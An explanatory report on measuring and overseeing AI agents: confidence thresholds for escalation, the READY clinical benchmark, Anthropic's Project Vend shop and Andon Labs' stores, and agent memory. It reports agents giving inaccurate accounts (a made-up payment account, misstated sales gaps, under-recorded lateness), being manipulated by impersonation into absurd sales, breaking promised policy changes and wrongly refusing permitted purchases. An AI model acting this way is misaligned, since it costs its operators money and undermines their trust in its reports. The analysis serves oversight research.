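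A low ECE doesn't make confidence useful for choosing which cases to escalate. An agent that reports 90 per cent confidence for every refund and is right nine times in ten has an ECE of zero, but the shop can't use its confidence to pick out the wrong tenth. To do that, the shop needs confidence to be higher when the agent is right than when it is wrong. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence assigned at random would score 50 per cent on average. An agent that always reports 99 per cent when it is right and 97 per cent when it is wrong scores 100 per cent, even though it is badly overconfident about its mistakes.

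### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the shop, still using the old model, accepts every decision at or above some level of confidence and has a clerk decide the rest. If *c* is the share of cases it accepts, *a* is the share of those that are right, and *h* is the share of escalated cases that come out right after review, then the reliability of the whole process is

*R* = *c*·*a* + (1 − *c*)·*h*

| Accept without review | Share automated | Errors among automated cases | Reliability if clerks are right 90% of the time | Reliability if clerks are right 98% of the time |
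|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | – | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Confidence of 95% or more | 60% | 5.0% | 93.0% | 96.2% |
| Confidence of 75% or more | 90% | 8.0% | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| Everything | 100% | 10.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Automating more cases always lets more of the agent's errors through. Whether the whole process gets worse depends on how accurate the clerks are. If they are right 98 per cent of the time, every additional review helps, but if they are right only 90 per cent of the time, the shop does best not to have them review cases where the agent is confident, because the agent is right more often than they are in those cases.

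### How READY tests an oversight policy

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this trade-off to professional work. The paper comes from Scale AI, which tests AI models and supplies data for training them. Ordinary benchmarks score an agent working alone, but READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) evaluates it together with an oversight policy, the rule for when a person steps in. The aim is to find the cheapest policy that reaches a chosen reliability.

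Their one worked test uses 750 clinical audits from a benchmark that several of them had helped to build. In each audit, the agent gets a patient's record and a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. For that question, it has to establish the patient's normal creatinine level (creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail), find the time of the scan, read the later results, rule out long-term dialysis and apply the clinical definition. It then answers yes, no, indeterminate for lack of data, or indeterminate because the case is medically ambiguous, and states its confidence as a percentage.

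Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 systems on every case. These included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, each run through an agent program such as Claude Code. In the accept-or-escalate setting, the agent finishes its audit before anyone decides whether to review it, so the choice of threshold can't affect the run. The researchers could therefore save the 12,000 runs and test any number of thresholds on them.

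They split the cases at random into two halves of 375. On one half, they looked for the threshold that needed the least review to reach the target plus a margin of 5 points. They then applied that threshold unchanged to the other half. The policy qualified only if a lower confidence bound on its reliability, not just the estimate, met the target.

The margin is there because a threshold that looks best on one set of cases usually does so partly by luck. Across all targets, 95 per cent of policies qualified with the margin and only 46 per cent without it. GLM-5.2 failed even with the margin. At a target of 76 per cent, it needed review for just 10.9 per cent of cases and had an estimated reliability of 76.2 per cent, but the lower bound was 72.5 per cent.

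### Two agents with nearly the same accuracy

On the half of the cases used to choose thresholds, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5 per cent of the time. At the target of 76 per cent, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 of 29.6 per cent, so a clinician would have to check 96 more audits per thousand with GPT-5.4. Chatrath and colleagues attribute the gap to the quality of the confidence figures, which had an AUROC of 68 per cent for Sonnet 5 and 60 per cent for GPT-5.4. They picked the two models before looking at results on the other half.

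Both policies met the target, but Sonnet 5's reached an estimated 85.6 per cent reliability with less review, compared with 82.8 per cent for GPT-5.4's. Part of that advantage comes from accuracy. The published results by verdict imply that, working alone on the second half of the cases, Sonnet 5 was right about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 about 69 per cent. The difference in review is still good evidence that ranking matters, because the thresholds were set on the first half, where the two were almost equally accurate.

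The share of cases that need review to reach a single target is a noisy measure, because an operator can set a useful threshold only between confidence values that the agent reports. Gemini-3.1-Pro reported five distinct values, and no threshold reached the target plus the margin without sending every case to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did. Yet Qwen needed review of 61.9 per cent of cases, compared with 33.9 per cent for MiniMax, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

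Accuracy and AUROC had almost no correlation across the 16 systems (−0.12), so an operator can't predict from a leaderboard how well an agent's confidence will pick out its errors. The agents' stated confidence was also a poor guide to how often each kind of answer was right:

| Agent's verdict | Average stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 89.4% | 85.6% |
| No | 89.1% | 65.7% |
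| Indeterminate: lack of data | 83.9% | 54.4% |
| Indeterminate: medically ambiguous | 79.7% | 33.6% |

If a hospital's agents answered "no" more often and "yes" less often one month, their average confidence would hardly change, even though "no" answers were wrong more than twice as often as "yes" answers.

Chatrath and colleagues also tried sending every indeterminate verdict to a person, whatever its confidence, and applying the threshold only to the rest. They expected this to waste reviewers' time, since an indeterminate verdict can be the right answer, but it needed slightly less review on average, 48.9 per cent of cases compared with 53.0 per cent. They suggest that a policy that could use both the type of verdict and its confidence would do better than one using either alone. An operator who already knows which kinds of answer tend to be wrong should probably start by sending those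 to a person.

### What the result assumes about reviewers

No clinician reviewed any of the escalated audits. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90 per cent of them would come out right after review, however hard they were, and repeated the analysis with other values:

| Assumed accuracy after review | Review needed by GPT-5.4 | Review needed by Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
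| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

The gap of about ten points therefore holds only for one assumed level of reviewer accuracy. It nearly disappears if reviewers are always right and almost triples if they are right 80 per cent of the time.

In the published figures for both systems, about 55 per cent of the escalated verdicts were already right. For clinicians to reach the assumed 90 per cent accuracy, they would have to find and correct about 78 per cent of the wrong verdicts without changing any of the right ones. That is close to the 80 per cent detection rate of the refund clerks in their good year, and far above the 14 per cent of Anthropic's paid testers who refused a dangerous command. The tasks are very different, but an operator shouldn't assume that reviewers will catch 78 per cent of the errors, especially as the escalated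 cases are selected for their difficulty.

READY helps address this uncertainty by reporting the lowest reviewer accuracy at which a policy would still qualify. For Sonnet 5 this minimum was 67.7 per cent, which means correcting about 28 per cent of the wrong verdicts that reach the reviewer. For GPT-5.4 it was 80.5 per cent, or about 56 per cent of the wrong verdicts. A hospital could measure its own reviewers' accuracy on a few hundred escalated cases and see whether they meet the minimum.

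A target of 76 per cent is also modest, since the best agents were right 75.7 per cent of the time without review. At a target of 85 per cent, every system needed review of more than 90 per cent of cases, but this has little to do with the agents. The target plus the 5-point margin equals the 90 per cent accuracy that the researchers assumed for reviewers, and almost the only way to reach that is to review every case.

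The results also depend on what counts as success. About 22 per cent of runs had a serious fault in how the agent reached its verdict. If right verdicts with such a fault count as failures, average review over all the targets rises from 53.0 to 69.8 per cent, and the figures for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 become 46.9 and 41.6 per cent. Chatrath and colleagues write that neither model is deployable under this stricter definition, but their table shows that both qualify.

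### Evidence, recommendation and confidence

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) objects to letting an agent's stated confidence determine how far an organisation trusts it. The paper separates three outputs that people tend to merge. In the refund shop, the evidence would be the estimated probability that the kettle broke in transit, the recommendation would be a full refund, and the confidence would be the agent's rating of its own answer.

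In Dixon's model, the organisation blends the AI's recommendation with that of an established process it trusts. The weight on the AI depends on the evidence, the AI's track record and how much an error would matter. Dixon proves that this weight stays the same if only the AI's stated confidence changes. The proof is sound but not very informative, because the model leaves confidence out of everything the organisation is trying to maximise. For the same reason, his simulation of this point could hardly have come out differently.

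Dixon also compared six policies in simulated investment markets. A confidence threshold came fourth overall. It tied for the best average rank on investment performance but did poorly on a second score, which penalised relying on the AI when the risk was high. Dixon's own policy came first, helped by a large lead on that second score, which closely resembles what he designed the policy to maximise. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a confidence threshold would work in a refund shop or a hospital.

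READY's results don't really contradict Dixon, because Chatrath and colleagues use stated confidence only to rank cases and set the threshold from how often the agent was right in the past. A threshold of 95 per cent for one agent might give the same accuracy as 80 per cent for another. Dixon's separation of confidence from estimated probability is still worth copying in a decision log. If an agent's confidence in claims about cracked kettles rises from 85 to 95 per cent but its estimated probability of transit damage doesn't change, it has learned nothing new about the kettles.

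Confidence also doesn't account for the cost of a mistake. If every error loses the full amount, a £2,000 refund with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong has an expected loss of £100, while a £20 refund with a 20 per cent chance has an expected loss of £4. A single confidence threshold of 90 per cent would send the small refund to a clerk and approve the large one without review. Dixon's risk measure multiplies uncertainty and recent changes in belief by the expected cost. READY lets an operator add a limit on severe losses, but the clinical test counts every wrong verdict equally.

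### When a person steps in halfway

Replaying saved runs works only if people wait for the agent to finish. Suppose a clinician notices and corrects an error during an audit: the agent has taken the wrong creatinine reading as the patient's normal level. The rest of the run may then differ from the saved one, including how long it takes and whether the agent gets the right answer. To compare ten policies that let people intervene mid-run on 750 cases, an operator would need 7,500 runs of each agent, with real or simulated people taking part. Chatrath and colleagues describe how to evaluate such policies but haven't tested any.

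*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives some idea of why these interventions are difficult. It traces the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Errors typically entered about a fifth of the way through a run. An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 31 per cent of the runs, but no response completely removed the error from the plans and facts that the agents were using. Typically the agents changed the next step and kept the false belief behind it. No people took part in these runs, a language model did the tracing without a human check, and the sample excludes any run that a correction rescued. But the pattern does suggest that a log should record what a reviewer corrected as well as that she intervened, because a clinician who tells the agent to recheck the scan time, for example, has not fixed a wrong creatinine reading.

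### When the cases or the model change

A qualified threshold applies only to the kind of cases and the version of the agent that were tested. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish changes by how much work they create. If the operator changes only the target, the review cost or the assumed accuracy of reviewers, she can recalculate from saved runs. If she changes the definition of success, she can rescore the saved runs, provided they contain the necessary information. If she changes the model, its instructions or its tools, or if the cases change, she has to repeat the whole test with new runs.

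The refund shop shows what can happen if nobody does. It accepts decisions with at least 95 per cent confidence. When the new model arrives, escalations fall from 40 to 10 per cent of cases, but errors among the accepted cases rise from 5 to 9 per cent. Clerks are right 98 per cent of the time, so overall reliability drops from 96.2 to 91.7 per cent, even though the fall in escalations looks like an improvement. None of the confidence levels in the table would now give the shop 95 per cent reliability unless clerks decided every case.

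A newer model does not always need less review. At the 76 per cent target, GPT-5.5 needed review on 21.3 per cent of the audits, and the newer GPT-5.6-Sol needed it on 32.5 per cent. An operator who switches models knows when the change happened, but changes in the cases are harder to notice. Chatrath and colleagues leave it to others to design monitoring for such changes.

### What to plot

A chart of calibration over time should use the same bins every month and mark each change to the model or its instructions. It should show average confidence and the share of correct decisions separately for each bin, because ECE is the same whether the agent is 5 points too confident or 5 points too cautious. Common types of case should have their own charts. The clinical agents were slightly overconfident when they answered "yes" and severely overconfident when they answered "no", and a combined chart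 would show a level of overconfidence between the two.

The escalation rate is informative only when reliability is held fixed. Each month, the operator can apply a range of thresholds to the cases whose right answers she knows and, using her reviewers' measured accuracy, find the smallest share of cases she could have escalated while still meeting the reliability target. If that share falls, the process needs less human work for the same quality. She should plot it on the same chart as the actual escalation rate. In the refund shop, with a target of 95 per cent, the actual rate falls from 40 to 10 per cent when the new model arrives, while the rate needed to meet the target rises from 40 to 100 per cent.

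The error rate among unescalated cases is the most direct warning that a threshold has stopped working, but it is the hardest of the three to get because nobody normally looks at those cases. The operator has to get someone to check a random sample. If the shop checks 300 and finds 15 errors, its estimate is 5 per cent, but the true rate could easily be 7. With a sample that small, the monthly figure will vary even if the true rate hasn't changed, so the shop should plot the uncertainty with it and look at several months together before moving the threshold.

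## Project Vend: whether an AI-run shop improved

Operators who can't establish whether each of an agent's decisions was right can sometimes measure the combined result, such as a shop's profit or loss. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of real businesses, let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was doing much better by the end of the year, but the two companies had kept changing the set-up, so it is hard to say which change was responsible.

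### What the agent decided

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, covers roughly the shop's first month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 and had instructions to make a profit. It chose what to stock, searched the web for suppliers, set prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Almost all the customers were Anthropic employees.

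Andon Labs' staff charged an hourly fee to stock the shelves but answered the agent's questions for free, so the shop's accounts left out the cost of their advice. The agent could not pay for goods itself, so every purchase went through a person. It could set prices and discounts without anyone's approval.

The shop lost money under Claudius, the AI agent running it. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes, which were popular with staff, without checking what they cost. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from buying a large batch of the cubes to sell at a loss. Claudius raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus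 fruit.

The discounts show most clearly how little Claudius learned. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25 per cent off when they made up 99 per cent of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. A log of that conversation would contain a mistake, a correction and a promise to change, which would look like learning to anyone who didn't check later prices.

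### The changes in phase two

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a shop with newer models, better tools, required procedures and more agents. Claude Sonnet 4 replaced the original model, and Sonnet 4.5 later replaced Sonnet 4. Anthropic didn't train either model specially for shopkeeping.

Several of the new tools addressed particular failures. The inventory system now always showed what the shop had paid for each item, which made it harder to sell at a loss by accident. Payment links let Claudius collect money before ordering anything. Claudius also got a web browser for comparing suppliers, a system for tracking customers and orders, and a way to set reminders.

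Anthropic then rewrote the instructions so that when a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before quoting either. Its prices rose and its promised delivery times lengthened, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts requiring this procedure among the changes that helped most.

Two more agents joined the shop. Clothius designed and ordered custom clothing and other merchandise. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, set targets for Claudius, such as selling 100 items in a week, and decided whether to grant Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently.

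As phase two went on, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic still doubted that the shop could reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. The shop also grew from one location to three, adding New York and London, and the figures combine them all. Combining locations can reduce the number of losing weeks even if none of the locations improves. For example, suppose each location makes an average of $20 a week, with a standard deviation of $50, and weekly profits follow a bell curve. One location would lose money in about 34 per cent of weeks, while three together would do so in about 24 per cent if their profits varied independently. Separate charts for each location would avoid this problem.

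### An AI supervisor that usually agreed

Seymour Cash approved roughly 89 per cent of Claudius's requests for leniency, refusing more than a hundred and granting about eight times as many. That is a little below the rate at which programmers approve Claude Code's requests, and just as hard to interpret, since some customers presumably deserved their refunds. Operators could estimate how often the supervisor catches bad requests by planting some that any competent manager would refuse.

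After Seymour Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Without the dollar amounts, we can't tell whether the shop became stricter. For example, if it had been giving 100 discounts worth $2 each and 10 refunds worth $15 each, they would have cost it $350. With 20 discounts and 30 refunds, the cost would rise to $490, an increase that a manager who tracked only discounts would miss.

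Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money despite its chief executive, Seymour Cash. Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, the agent it supervised, and shared many of its blind spots, so it was poorly placed to catch the mistakes Claudius was most likely to make. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. A human employee had to tell the agents that American law has banned such contracts since 1958.

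The supervisor did not always do its own job well either. In one message it reported quarterly sales of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, and misstated the remaining gap by $63.55. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic tightened their instructions.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers months of operation of seven vending machines in the offices of several companies, found no case where a subordinate agent such as Claudius tried to overrule or get round its chief executive. So an agent can follow its supervisor's decisions and still gain little if those decisions are poor.

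Clothius did better. Anthropic thinks this was partly because it had a distinct job, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink. Andon Labs has kept both features in its later shops, where a lead agent directs others that specialise in purchasing, customers and deliveries, according to Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026).

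### Mistakes that never reached the accounts

Claudius remained easy to exploit. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, it tried to hire him as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Another employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that a member of staff had won the job of chief executive, and the project's organisers had to put Seymour Cash back in charge.

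People stopped these plans before they cost much, so the profit figures barely reflect them. Some of the mistakes in Andon Labs' August report were far larger. An agent running on Sonnet 4 sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. During the same promotion it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for a dollar, and it estimated that the goods it had promised would cost $493,345, against revenue of $40. After someone questioned the finances, it asked Andon Labs for advice and then cancelled orders. Elsewhere, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and convinced an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No one received a laptop, because a person still had to complete each purchase.

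Profit therefore reflects both the agents' decisions and the work of the people who step in when those decisions are bad. If Andon Labs' staff had become quicker at spotting trouble, profits could have risen while the agents made as many bad decisions as before. A record of each time staff stepped in, with an estimate of what the decision would have cost, would separate the agents' improvement from the staff's.

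### Which change made the difference?

Accounts of the project differ on what helped the shop. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* attributes the profits to newer models and tools. According to Learning Library, a website that summarises videos, Anthropic's own film about the project credits the supervising agent and the new division of work. In its written report, Anthropic gives more credit to procedures and tools and doubts that the supervisor helped.

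The project can't settle this, because the changes overlapped. Anthropic acknowledges that it went on altering the system throughout and that no clean line separates the two phases. Take just two of the changes, the newer model and the required price check, and suppose that the share of quotes below cost fell from 40 to 5 per cent. Both columns of this invented example fit that result:

| Set-up | Quotes below cost if the model mattered most | Quotes below cost if the price check mattered most |
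|---|---|---|
| Old model, no price check | 40% | 40% |
| New model, no price check | 8% | 36% |
| Old model, price check | 34% | 9% |
| New model, price check | 5% | 5% |

Comparing the shop before and after uses only the first and last rows, but the operator needs the middle rows to decide what to do next. She should pay for upgrades if the model mattered most, but if the price check did, she could keep a cheaper model and write more checks.

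Andon Labs reported in August that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit despite regular help from staff, even though some already ran on Sonnet 4 and one deployment already had a chief executive. So neither a newer model nor a supervisor was enough by itself, at least with Sonnet 4 and the tools available at the time. This fits Anthropic's view that procedures and tools mattered most, but it also fits a large gain from Sonnet 4.5.

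Changes outside the software could have helped too. Customers had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts, which changed the case mix. Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, and custom tungsten cubes became much easier to sell at a profit.

Testing every combination of the four main changes (model, tools, procedures and added agents) would take 16 versions of the shop. A smaller test needs only five: the full set-up, and four others that each lack one of the changes. Running these in successive weeks would be a poor test, because sales are low enough that one large order of cubes can decide whether a week makes money. All seven machines in Andon Labs' report had sold only a little over $14,000 of goods in total. A better test would put several hundred saved customer requests to all five versions and count the quotes below cost. This works for first quotes but not for haggling, because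 the customer's next message depends on the agent's reply. To test haggling, the operators could assign customers at random to different versions, or introduce each change in one office before the others.

The operators came close to a useful comparison when they let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the phase-one and phase-two set-ups, because these new customers had not grown bored with tricking the agent. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters talked the agent into giving away its whole stock, and the machine went bankrupt. But to learn how much phase two had helped, the operators would have needed people to try the same tricks on both versions. Preferably, different people would have tested each version, because reporters who had tricked one would know how to trick the other.

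### Do written procedures work as memory?

Anthropic says that bureaucracy matters because checklists provide "a kind of institutional memory" that helps staff avoid common mistakes. This is close to Levitt and March's idea that organisations store lessons in routines. The price check fits that idea, because the lesson of the tungsten cubes stayed in the instructions through two changes of model. But the people running the project drew that lesson and put it there. Claudius had been able to keep notes since phase one, but it still went back to giving discounts.

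Anthropic gives no figures for the price check alone, and the new research tools were added in the same phase. A rule to research prices would also have achieved little without a good way to research them.

For its next experiment, in 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, with human employees. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reports that Luna wrote its own staff handbook, under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could bring a written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. One worker was then late for 17 of 23 shifts, once opening the shop 68 minutes late. Luna excused each incident at first, which kept the worker below the threshold because the rule counted only unexcused lateness. TechFeed, summarising an article in The Decoder, adds that Luna formally recorded just 6 of the 17 late arrivals.

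Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna then proposed a verbal warning, on the grounds that it had no earlier formal step on file. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it that formal conversations had already taken place. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, gives a different history, in which Luna had issued warnings and arranged training for months. The sources also differ on the model, which is Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Stan's article and Opus 4.8 in an Andon Labs post reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026).

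So a written rule works as memory only if something brings it up when it applies. The price check was part of Claudius's instructions for handling any new product request, whereas Luna had to remember that a handbook existed. Even when a rule is in view, an agent may not follow it. *It's Not a Missing Rule (2026)*, one team's account of its own agents, reports that when they failed, the relevant rule was nearly always already in the text the model was processing. If that holds more widely, software should enforce important rules where it can, for example by refusing to send a quote until the agent has entered a cost, or by counting late arrivals directly from the time clock.

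Andon Market's finances are no easier to interpret than the first shop's. NDTV reports that its balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, a drop of $38,814. Rent is $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), or $37,500 over the same period. The shop roughly broke even before rent if the rent came out of that balance, but did far worse if Andon Labs paid it separately.

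The dismissal would also be easy to misread in a decision log. Before Luna recommended it, people at Andon Labs had reminded Luna of the policy, asked whether the worker was still a good fit and supplied the missing history. They then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, so a log of only recommendations and approvals would show a decision that people accepted unchanged. To count the earlier help, the log needs an entry for each prompt a person gives before the agent decides, as well as for each override afterwards.

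## Past decisions as precedents: when they help agents and when they spread mistakes

Luna's staff handbook made no difference to the lateness case until someone told Luna to look for it. Operators can avoid that problem by having software search past decisions before each new one and show the agent any that look relevant. Agents tend to follow such precedents closely, which helps if the earlier decisions were right but leads them to repeat any mistakes. They may cite just as many precedents in either case.

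### How a decision becomes a precedent

Suppose the refund shop's agent gives a full refund for a cracked kettle because photographs show that the supplier packed it without padding. The shop stores the request, the decision and the reason. Three weeks later, another customer reports that a toaster from the same supplier arrived dented. Software searches the stored cases, finds the kettle case and gives it to the agent to read before deciding. The agent proposes a full refund and may cite the kettle case in its explanation. Without the stored reason, the agent couldn't tell whether the first refund depended on the packing, the photographs or the kettle's price, so it couldn't tell whether the case was relevant to the toaster.

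Most systems search by similarity. A model called an encoder converts each request into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists **a** and **b**, the software typically calculates

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The similarity score for two cases is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. The software retrieves the few cases with the highest scores.

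Two entries can have almost the same wording but apply to different cases. Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*, give the example of invoice rules that differ between two subsidiaries of a company. The text of a rule may not mention the subsidiary, so a search by meaning can't pick the right rule. They therefore label each entry with details such as its process and business unit, filter by those labels, and then search the remaining entries by meaning.

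The operator also has to choose whether to store the whole case or a short lesson drawn from it, such as "refund transit damage from this supplier without asking for the item back". Lessons take up less space and are easier for people to review, but experiments suggest that agents use the two very differently.

Gupta and Garg (2025) argue in *AI's Trillion-Dollar Opportunity* that ordinary business software records what a company decided but not why. They expect the next great software platforms to be "context graphs", which link each decision to the policies, exceptions and precedents behind it. Their examples are start-ups, including Regie, Maximor and PlayerZero. Gupta and Garg both work for the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, which has announced an investment in Maximor. The examples show that companies are building such records, but not that agents with access to them make better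 decisions. The research firm Forrester replied in *We’ve Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years* that many disciplines were already building pieces of this graph.

### A test with stored rules

Kirchdorfer and colleagues at the business software company SAP tested whether stored company knowledge helps an agent that handles purchase requests. They wrote nine documents for a fictional company. Five covered procurement and contained 11 rules, and the other four covered unrelated subjects such as human resources. In each of ten scenarios, an employee asks the agent to buy something. The agent has to create a request with the right material, quantity and vendor, or refuse if the purchase would break a rule.

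The researchers ran each scenario four times with each of two models in three set-ups:

| What the agent could consult | Right with GPT-4.1 | Right with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the employee's message | 30% | 30% |
| The five document passages most similar to the message | 70% | 80% |
| Structured organisational memory | 88% | 95% |

The memory held rules and no past cases. Software had split the documents into entries that each contained one rule, where it applied, what it required, its purpose and its source. The memory outperformed document search partly because of rules that apply to everything. In one scenario, an employee asks for notebooks without giving a cost centre, the code that shows which department pays. A finance policy requires one for every purchase but doesn't mention notebooks, so the similarity search missed it and the agent created the request. A store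 of past cases could easily have the same weakness. The most similar cases would be other notebook orders, and the agent could learn the rule from them only if somebody had once refused an order for lacking a cost centre.

Most of the remaining errors were wrongful refusals. Kirchdorfer and colleagues traced them to a rule that the software had extracted too broadly, so the agent applied it to purchases that the rule wasn't meant to cover. In a company where many agents share one memory, all of them could make the same wrongful refusals. Employees would probably complain about these, but few would complain about a purchase that the agent wrongly approved.

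The evidence is thin, and the researchers call their results preliminary. Each percentage comes from 40 runs, so the gap between 80 and 95 per cent is six runs, and four runs of the same scenario are hardly independent. The researchers wrote the rules, the scenarios and the right answers themselves. They left out the obvious comparison with an agent that reads all nine documents, arguing that a large company couldn't work that way. Their design lets repeated human corrections become new rules once an expert approves them, but the test included no such corrections. The test therefore supports giving agents well-organised policies but provides little evidence on whether they should learn from past decisions.

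### When agents store their own cases

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested the use of past cases, including ones the agents had decided themselves. The three agents were built on the small model GPT-4o-mini. The first writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, the second predicts the path a car should take, and the third identifies the type of attack in network traffic. Before each task, the software retrieved the four most similar earlier cases for the patient-record agent, one for the driving agent and three for the network agent.

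Each agent started with 100 or 180 stored cases and then worked through between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks. The researchers varied which of its finished cases went into the store:

| Cases added to the store | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that match the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

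The percentages are the share of tasks each agent got right. Two of the three agents did clearly worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. All three did best when they stored only correct cases.

Xiong and colleagues attribute this to "experience-following", meaning that the more a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. That correlation is weak evidence by itself, because similar tasks should have similar answers. Stronger evidence comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers kept the driving agent's retrieved cases the same but replaced the stored answers with correct ones. Performance was better from the start, and the gap widened over time for the agent that stored everything and for the one that used a language model as its filter. Errors in the store were therefore damaging later decisions and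 accumulating.

The filter can help even if it isn't very good. With a language model as its filter, the patient-record agent got about 750 questions right but added 1,781 cases to its store, so at least 58 per cent of the cases that the model approved must have been wrong. Accuracy was still nearly double what it was when the agent added no cases, perhaps because code that gives a wrong answer can still show how to query the database. The driving agent, however, did worse with a language model as its filter than with just its original 180 cases.

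Deleting cases can help too, if the operator knows which ones to delete. One rule in the study removes cases that the software has seldom retrieved lately. Another removes a case after a minimum number of uses if the decisions that used it turned out badly on average. When those decisions were judged against known right answers, the second rule raised accuracy from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent on network attacks and from 38.9 to 42.7 per cent on patient records. When a language model judged them instead, the same rule cut accuracy on network attacks from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent.

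The paper's main reported gain is about 10 percentage points over storing everything, but this seems to average two very different results. With both deletion rules in use, the mean gain across the three agents was about 17 points when known answers guided the additions and deletions, and 4.5 points when a language model guided them. An operator who doesn't know the right answers should expect a gain closer to 4.5 points, unless people check the cases carefully.

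### Whole cases and short lessons

GPT-4o-mini was already a modest model in 2025, and a stronger one might reason more before copying a precedent. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) included newer models such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. They tampered with the stored experience of four memory systems and checked whether the agents' results changed on tasks including web shopping, simulated housework, mathematics and general knowledge.

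When the researchers removed the contents of stored whole cases, shuffled their steps or substituted cases from unrelated tasks, performance usually fell sharply. Similar changes to condensed lessons hardly affected performance. One system stored only condensed lessons, so whole cases couldn't have drawn attention away from them. Removing its lessons made it worse at tasks on websites, but replacing their text with meaningless symbols made little difference. The lessons' benefit therefore seems to have come mostly from having a block of text in that position. Larger models did better overall but made just as little use of the lessons.

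Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations: many lessons are too vague to guide an action, models favour their immediate context over retrieved text, and on some tasks the model already has enough information. However, they rely on success rates to infer whether an agent used a lesson, so one that improved ten decisions and spoiled ten others would appear to have been ignored.

This seems to conflict with the SAP test, where short written rules made a large difference. Those rules probably helped because they were specific and the model couldn't have known them. An agent couldn't work out from general knowledge that this company requires a cost centre for notebooks. The wrongful refusals also suggest that the agent used the content of the rules, since a rule with the wrong scope couldn't have caused them otherwise. An operator who wants to keep lessons instead of cases should therefore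 write down what the company requires and when, and leave out advice such as "check the details carefully".

### Retrieved, cited, influential and correct

A log can show that an agent had a precedent without showing that it used it, so operators need four separate measures:

- *Retrieved*: the software placed the precedent before the agent. The software can log this exactly.
- *Cited*: the agent named the precedent in its answer (the citation rate).
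- *Influential*: the decision would have been different without the precedent (the influence rate).
- *Correct*: the decision was right by some standard outside the agent, such as a blind audit.

An agent can copy an earlier refund decision without citing it, or cite one that didn't affect its answer. It can also follow a precedent exactly and still be wrong, because the precedent was wrong or didn't fit the case.

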